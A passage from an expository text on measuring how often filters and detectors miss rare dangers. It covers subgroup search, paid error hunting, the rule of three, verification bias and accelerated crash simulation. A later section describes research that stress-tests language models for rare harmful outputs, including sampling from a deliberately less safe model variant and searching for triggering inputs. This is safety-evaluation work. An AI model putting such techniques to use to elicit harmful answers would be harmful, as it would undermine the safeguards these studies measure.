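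The detector then went live and raised no alarms in 12 days of observation. Wu reported the share of correct alarms as undefined and did not count the lack of alarms as a success. This was right, because a detector that had stopped working would also have raised no alarms.

### Automated searches for weak subgroups

Software can also search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly, without anyone naming the groups in advance. Plumb and colleagues describe the usual approach for images. One model turns each image into a list of numbers, which software may then shorten. Each list is treated as a point in a space, and another model learns which regions of that space contain systematic errors by the model being tested. A person then looks at the images from each region and tries to describe what they have in common.

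A person's description of a model's blind spot can easily be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from two search algorithms, PlaneSpot and *Domino* (2022), and others were random selections of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model was weak.

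The researchers found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was clearly better than random errors. A group that looked consistent was no more likely to reveal a real weakness. Descriptions from the two algorithms' groups were correct 61% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when they fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown.

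A likely reason is that the algorithms select errors, so a group might contain only the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong, even if the model handles most such photographs well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats these searches as a source of hypotheses, and proposes gathering all the examples that belong to a group before testing whether the model is weak on it.

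Chance can also produce convincing patterns when software searches through many properties. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) shuffle each property's labels among the examples to see how large a difference can arise by luck. They report a pattern only if it exceeds a threshold based on the shuffled labels and appears in a separate set of examples.

The researchers built a known difficulty into a test of 160 questions, and the method confirmed six patterns, five of them related to that difficulty. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups with high error rates, but none of the properties the researchers had chosen to test passed their checks.

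The model may still have had weak subgroups. In simulations with similar sample sizes, the method detected a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It detected differences 80% of the time only when they reached roughly 36 to 47 points. Rare dangers are even harder to detect because a deadly subgroup may have only a handful of examples.

It is also uncertain how well these methods would work on a car. Zhang (2025) notes in *GH-ESD* that most benchmarks use whole-image classification and simplified misleading cues, and leave out the spatial relationships that matter for locating objects. For a stopped truck, the position of the lane matters as much as the truck's appearance.

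Many evaluations, including the one in *CB-SLICE* (2026), compare the groups that software finds with error groups that researchers already know about. This measures how well the software rediscovers known errors, which is easier to score than how well it finds new ones. The software also needs labels showing which answers were wrong, so it cannot group unlabelled misses.

### Paying people to find confident errors

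Developers can also pay people to find the cases a classifier misses. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried this in 2011 with two classifiers that detected hate speech and adult content on web pages so that advertisers could avoid those pages.

Random checks are a very inefficient way to find a classifier's misses. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss. Reviewers often concentrate on pages where the classifier is unsure, but this steers them away from its confident mistakes.

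The researchers asked online workers to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, which other people verified. The design needed several changes:

- Workers at first waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier.
- Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers created a separate task for offensive pages that it had passed as harmless.
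- A flat bonus rewarded small and large mistakes equally, so the researchers paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

They compared the results with a standard check, which sampled equally from each range of the classifier's scores.

| Classifier | Errors in the standard sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

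About a quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had rated harmless with complete confidence. The errors also followed patterns, since a new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well. That model did poorly on the errors from the standard sample, so the two methods had found largely different weaknesses.

The workers chose what to submit, so 27% is not the classifier's error rate on ordinary pages. The experiment also covered only two classifiers, and searching the web is much easier than finding dangerous traffic scenes. For the speed filter, a company could pay people to search a library of recordings or build scenes in a simulator. It should check that the scenes are realistic, or it will pay for many errors that could never happen on a road.

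Later projects developed the idea. The 2020 CATS4ML challenge, described in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, rewarded participants for finding images that models misclassified. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes showing people a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and asking them for counterexamples. For the speed filter, the rule might be "anything not moving towards or away from a fixed point on the road is harmless", and the crossing pedestrian would be a counterexample.

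### What auditors fail to imagine

All these methods depend to some extent on people thinking of the right danger. A filter-off replay depends on this less than most, because people inspect every decision that changes, but it covers only the listed filters and the recorded situations.

Wu's study of the personal assistant suggests how serious this limit can be. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. Partway through, its operators reviewed 15 incidents and asked whether the audit as it stood before each one could have prevented it.

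| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The existing audit would have fully prevented the incident | 0 |
| It would have given a partial early warning | 2 |
| It missed the incident because nobody had thought of that kind of problem | 12 |
| Checks added afterwards would largely block a recurrence | 13 |

The last row includes checks that would do at least half the work of finding blind spots before deployment. Wu concludes that audits are good at stopping old failures from returning but poor at predicting new ones.

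A figure near zero was almost inevitable, because the study included only incidents that reached users while every automated indicator showed that the system was healthy. A failure that the audit had prevented could not have been among the 15. The 12 incidents that no one had imagined are better evidence, because they show why the audit failed.

The study is also small, covering one system over eight weeks. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build and run the system, classified the incidents themselves, so the checks had no independent judge. Designing a check is also much easier once the failure is known, so 13 out of 15 is weak evidence of how the new checks would handle a different problem.

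Wu's later detector gave a similar result on an even smaller test. It caught all six examples of known patterns and none of four new ones. Its design also prevented it from detecting 16 of the 24 recorded incidents, because they left no trace in the text it read. Until then, the operators had discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output as a user would. This is a good reason to have people keep sampling what a system does even when every check passes.

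### Independent teams and shared incidents

Auditors together might foresee more failures than a single team does. Johnson and colleagues provide some support for this. Three students looked at each group of photographs. For the groups that the algorithms had found, all three students gave the same explanation in only 25% of cases and three different explanations in 30%. More people therefore produced more hypotheses, although many were wrong and each needed testing.

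The workers in *Beat the Machine* also found errors that the standard check had missed. They brought a fresh perspective, but they also had different instructions and incentives, so the experiment does not show how much their independence contributed. Teams with the same training and test data may overlook the same things, so a second team is more useful if it starts with the filter list and raw recordings than if it reviews the first team's conclusions.

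Sharing incidents between teams could help because a failure that is new to one team is often familiar to another. Thirteen of the 22 incidents in Wu's full study fell into two broad classes. The first was lost error messages, and the second was missed operational steps or faulty diagnostic tools. Wu traces both classes to earlier research on cloud computing. Someone who knew that research might have thought of some of the missing checks, although knowing the general class is easier than predicting the particular failure.

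*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives another reason for optimism. Of 36 AI incidents with verifiable public records, 53% were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could have revealed from those that a known but missing check could have caught. The second kind made up most of the failures in three of the study's six categories, and shared reports could prompt other companies to add the missing checks. But public records contain only the failures that someone eventually noticed, so they too leave out the best-hidden cases.

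Reports also have to change what people test. After the 1989 cable strike near Kansas City, the FAA issued guidance on silenced areas, yet the Guam settings took effect six years later. In Wu's system, operators fixed a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same error in eight others. The operators turned some lessons into automatic scans of the whole system, and no recurrences of those errors had been recorded by the end of the study, although some of the scans had run for only a few weeks. Similarly, a carmaker that reads about another company's collision with a stopped truck could add the truck to its matched pairs and run them on every new version of its software.

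## Measuring how often a rare danger is missed

A team can find a blind spot without learning how often it causes a miss. For common errors, the team can run the system and count its failures. But most tests contain no example of a rare danger, so the system may have a perfect record only because it was never tested on one.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same chance, p, of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

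(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n.

After 50,000 trips without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day could still have a failure about every 17 days.

Even that is too optimistic if every trip follows the same route, as about 50,000 of Uber's did in Tempe. Such trips share the same junctions, street lights and traffic, so they are not independent, and each one adds little new evidence. They provide even less evidence about other roads.

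The number of dangerous encounters matters more than the number of trips. If 200 of the 50,000 trips include someone crossing away from a crosswalk at night, and the car handles all 200 correctly, the bound for that situation is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. If none of the trips includes such a crossing, they provide no bound for that situation.

### How far a car would have to drive

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match that rate demonstrably. They used the exact form of the rule of three:

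n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the level of confidence and R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure. At 95% confidence, the answer is 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

| Aim | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
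| Measure a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes so long because it requires observing about 96 deaths. The last row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. If they were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles to detect the difference in deaths.

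A developer could realistically drive enough miles to show that a car has a low crash rate. But most crashes are minor, and a car that rarely has them may still fail to brake for a truck stopped in its lane.

The test cars must also meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and with the same frequency, as Thomas (2016) noted in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Ten million miles on sunny highways would provide little evidence about city streets at night.

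Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later discussion on the same list, considers this unrealistic because developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. The contributor instead studies how much a period of safe driving adds to existing confidence in the car.

Under Bayes' rule, confidence after a test depends partly on confidence before it. Suppose a car causes either one death or ten deaths per 100 million miles. Ten million miles without a death are about 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate. Engineers who started out 50% confident in the lower rate would become 71% confident, and those who started at 90% would rise to 96%. Most of the second group's confidence comes from earlier evidence, so that evidence needs checking too.

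### Sampling what the filter cleared

If a filter keeps the items it clears, a team can look for misses among them. Suppose it clears 10 million items, of which 100, or 1 in 100,000, are dangerous. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Suppose a filter passes 10 million items, 100 of them dangerous, and reviewers check a random sample of 10,000. They would usually find no dangerous items. By the rule of three, that result would show only that the 10 million items probably include fewer than about 3,000 dangerous ones. If the filter had caught 300 other dangerous items, its true sensitivity would be 75%, but the audit could show only that it was probably at least about 9%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 items.

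A second, independent detector can make the search more efficient. The team samples heavily from the items that this detector finds suspicious and lightly from the rest, then corrects for the difference:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / πᵢ over the dangerous items found,

where πᵢ is the chance that item i had of entering the sample. A dangerous item with a one-in-five chance counts as five.

Suppose the second detector finds 10,000 of the cleared items suspicious, and these include 80 of the 100 misses. A typical sample of 10,000 might look like this:

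| | Cleared items | Sampled | Dangerous items found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Not suspicious | 9,990,000 | 8,000 | 0 | About 1,249 | 0 |

The audit has found 16 real misses to study, and its estimate of 80 is fairly close to the true 100. But the unsuspicious items are still a large source of uncertainty. The sample of 8,000 contained no misses, yet there could still be about 3,700 misses among the 9.99 million. In about one audit in 60, the sample would include one of the 20 misses in this group, and the estimate would jump to around 1,330. The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates average 100 over many audits, but a single estimate can be far from that.

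If the second detector had the same blind spot as the filter, all 100 misses would be among the unsuspicious items, and about 92% of audits would find none of them. A detector that uses a different sensor or different training data is therefore more useful than a second copy of the same model.

Uneven sampling can make sensitivity estimates much more precise when the groups are well chosen. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling 60 items from each of ten groups, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

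Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. The company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

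The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. But the risk scores come from Pinterest's own safety models, so the sample will rarely include violations that those models miss.

A language model then labels the sampled items, and its errors can distort the result. If θ is the true share of violations, r is the labeller's sensitivity and f is its false-alarm rate, then

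measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

When 1 in 1,000 items is a violation, a false-alarm rate f of 1 in 1,000 makes roughly half the positive labels wrong. Solving the equation for θ, the true violation rate, corrects for this, but when violations are much rarer than 1 in 1,000, even a tiny error in f makes the estimate of θ unreliable.

One remedy is to apply the correction only where real cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, applies it only to reports that a text search has already selected, about 78% of which were real cases. The number of cases the search missed needs a separate estimate.

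In a small audit, people can check every item the model labels dangerous. They should also check some items already known to be dangerous, because reviewers miss rare targets too, and their errors would make the estimate of the filter's misses too low.

User reports provide a cheaper check, but they can show only that sensitivity is below a certain level. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) gives this ceiling as

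sensitivity ≤ T / (T + C),

where T is the number of violations the platform correctly removed and C is the number that it left up and later confirmed from reports. With 300 removals and 20 confirmed reports, sensitivity is at most 94%. It could be much lower, since nobody may have reported the other misses. T also has to include violations removed by every other process the platform runs, or the ceiling will be too low.

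### Verification bias

Researchers overestimate a detector's sensitivity when they check mainly the cases it flagged, because they don't find most of the cases it missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this verification bias. In the extreme case, researchers who check none of the cleared cases will find no misses and report a sensitivity of 100%. A team testing two-stage screening would make the same mistake if it judged the first stage only by the requests that stage referred to the second.

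Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the problem with 500 imaginary patients scanned for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
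| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying the cancer rate for each scan result to all patients with that result gives 67 of 117, or 57%. This correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. If doctors chose patients for biopsy because of other worrying signs, there would be fewer than 50 cancers among patients with normal scans, and the true sensitivity would be higher than 57%.

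The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few patients. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. A study of a test for human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% among 435 women. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. A much larger study of heart scans found 32 misses, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its sensitivity only to 68% or 62%. The number of confirmed misses is therefore a better guide to an estimate's reliability than the number of patients.

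The bias has been common in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found it in 54% of them.

### Making rare crashes common in simulation

Importance sampling makes dangerous cases appear more often in a test than in real life, and then gives each one less weight. For a crash, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) over the tests that end in a crash,

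where n is the number of tests, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that sequence of events in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. Suppose a certain kind of sudden lane change happens on one trip in 10,000 in ordinary traffic and one trip in ten in the simulation. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash, so 200 such crashes in 10,000 simulated trips would mean a real rate of one in 50,000.

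In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to decide when to make traffic dangerous. The surrounding cars mostly behaved like cars in recordings of real driving. At selected moments, the network made one of them more likely to do something hazardous, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

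Such a network is hard to train because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues discarded the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. The network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data did not.

In a simulation of a two-lane highway, crashes rose from about 1.6 per 10 million tests to 3.2 per 1,000. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched those from ordinary simulation within the margin of error. The researchers then compared how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

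| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | About 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car reacted to virtual traffic, so a collision did no damage.

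The correction works only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate and every type of crash has some chance of appearing in the test. A small chance may not be enough in practice. One version of the training method concentrated on the wrong cases, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

The dangers that the simulator leaves out are a larger problem. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers, but their tests mainly covered two, road layout and moving objects, and the moving objects were other vehicles. A person pushing a bicycle across the road never appears in such a simulation, so reweighting cannot add that danger to the estimate. The margin of error will still shrink as the tests continue, because it covers only the dangers that the simulator can produce.

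A simulator that gives the driving software the exact positions of virtual cars bypasses any radar filter, so it cannot reveal what the filter misses.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Developers may test a language model on thousands of requests before release, while users send billions afterwards. The model's answers also vary, so a request that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one another time. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

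Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate risks that are too rare to appear in the test:

1. Estimate the probability, p, that each test request produces the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
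4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n requests.

Forecasts based on 900 test requests came within a factor of ten of the true highest risk among 90,000 requests in 86% of misuse tests. That is useful but imprecise, since a factor of ten is roughly the difference between one failure a month and one every three days. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

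Estimating p takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each. After 10,000 answers to each, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

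The researchers used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting them. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful, so its errors carry over into the estimates. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so testing one version of each request is not enough.

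Jones and colleagues assumed that the test requests came from the same distribution as those the model would receive after release. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined test sets that lack a rare, risky type of request. The fitted line then describes only the other types, so the forecast can be much too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested.

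A better curve might not help, because common requests may contain no information about how the model handles the rare type. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models so that risks on common inputs predicted risks on rare ones more accurately. In their two main experiments, a password game and a simple grid world, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training can use only the types of input in its data, so a type that nobody has collected could still make the forecast wrong.

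Importance sampling has a related weakness when the definition of harm changes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested two methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, that steer sampling towards one chosen danger. The methods' errors were below 8% for the original danger but rose to about 60% when the researchers widened the definition and reused the same samples, which contained too few of the newly included cases.

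Liu and colleagues' alternative samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through a batch of answers, copies those that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights to match. With the widest definition, its different versions had errors of about 1% to 14%. But a single run isn't guaranteed to give a good result. In another of their experiments, the spread between runs was larger than the average estimate.

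Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that methods that search for a triggering input return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events when they fail to find one. They argue that a method should be chosen based on how harmful each kind of error is. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the risk, even if another is more accurate on average.

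Estimates also go out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that the text models receive changes over time, so older test data predict a model's performance less well. A developer therefore needs to repeat the estimate with recent requests.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should report sensitivity separately for each important subgroup, with the number of dangerous cases and a margin of error. Invented results for a system that detects pedestrians might look like this:

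| Pedestrian | Dangerous cases tested | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a crosswalk | 400 | 392 | 98% | 96% to 99% |
| Crossing mid-block by day | 80 | 72 | 90% | 81% to 96% |
| Pushing a bicycle mid-block at night | 10 | 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| Using a wheelchair at night | 0 | – | Unknown | – |
| All | 490 | 474 | 97% | 95% to 98% |

The overall figure mostly reflects people using crosswalks. The system caught all ten people pushing a bicycle, but ten cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of nearly a third. By the rule of three, a team needs about 60 cases without a miss to show that sensitivity is at least 95%, and about 300 to show that it is at least 99%. For most rare dangers, that means using staged or simulated cases, and the report should say how many of each kind were used.

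The cases also need to differ. Sixty replays of the same crossing test only one situation, so the report should count distinct situations as well as trials. If the figures come from real use, it should also state how many cleared cases people checked and how they chose them.

Evaluators should measure false alarms separately, on ordinary inputs, and report what share of alarms would be correct given how often danger really occurs. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% takes about a million harmless inputs, which are usually much easier to collect than dangerous ones.

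If there are too many alarms to check, reviewers can sample from each range of scores and weight each range's results by the number of alarms in it. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) used this method to check matches in face-recognition data, with 100 samples across six ranges. Most of the extra checks went to the ranges just above the threshold, where errors were most likely.

The wheelchair row belongs in the table even though it contains no results. Without it, a reader could assume that the overall sensitivity of 97% applies to people who were not in the test.
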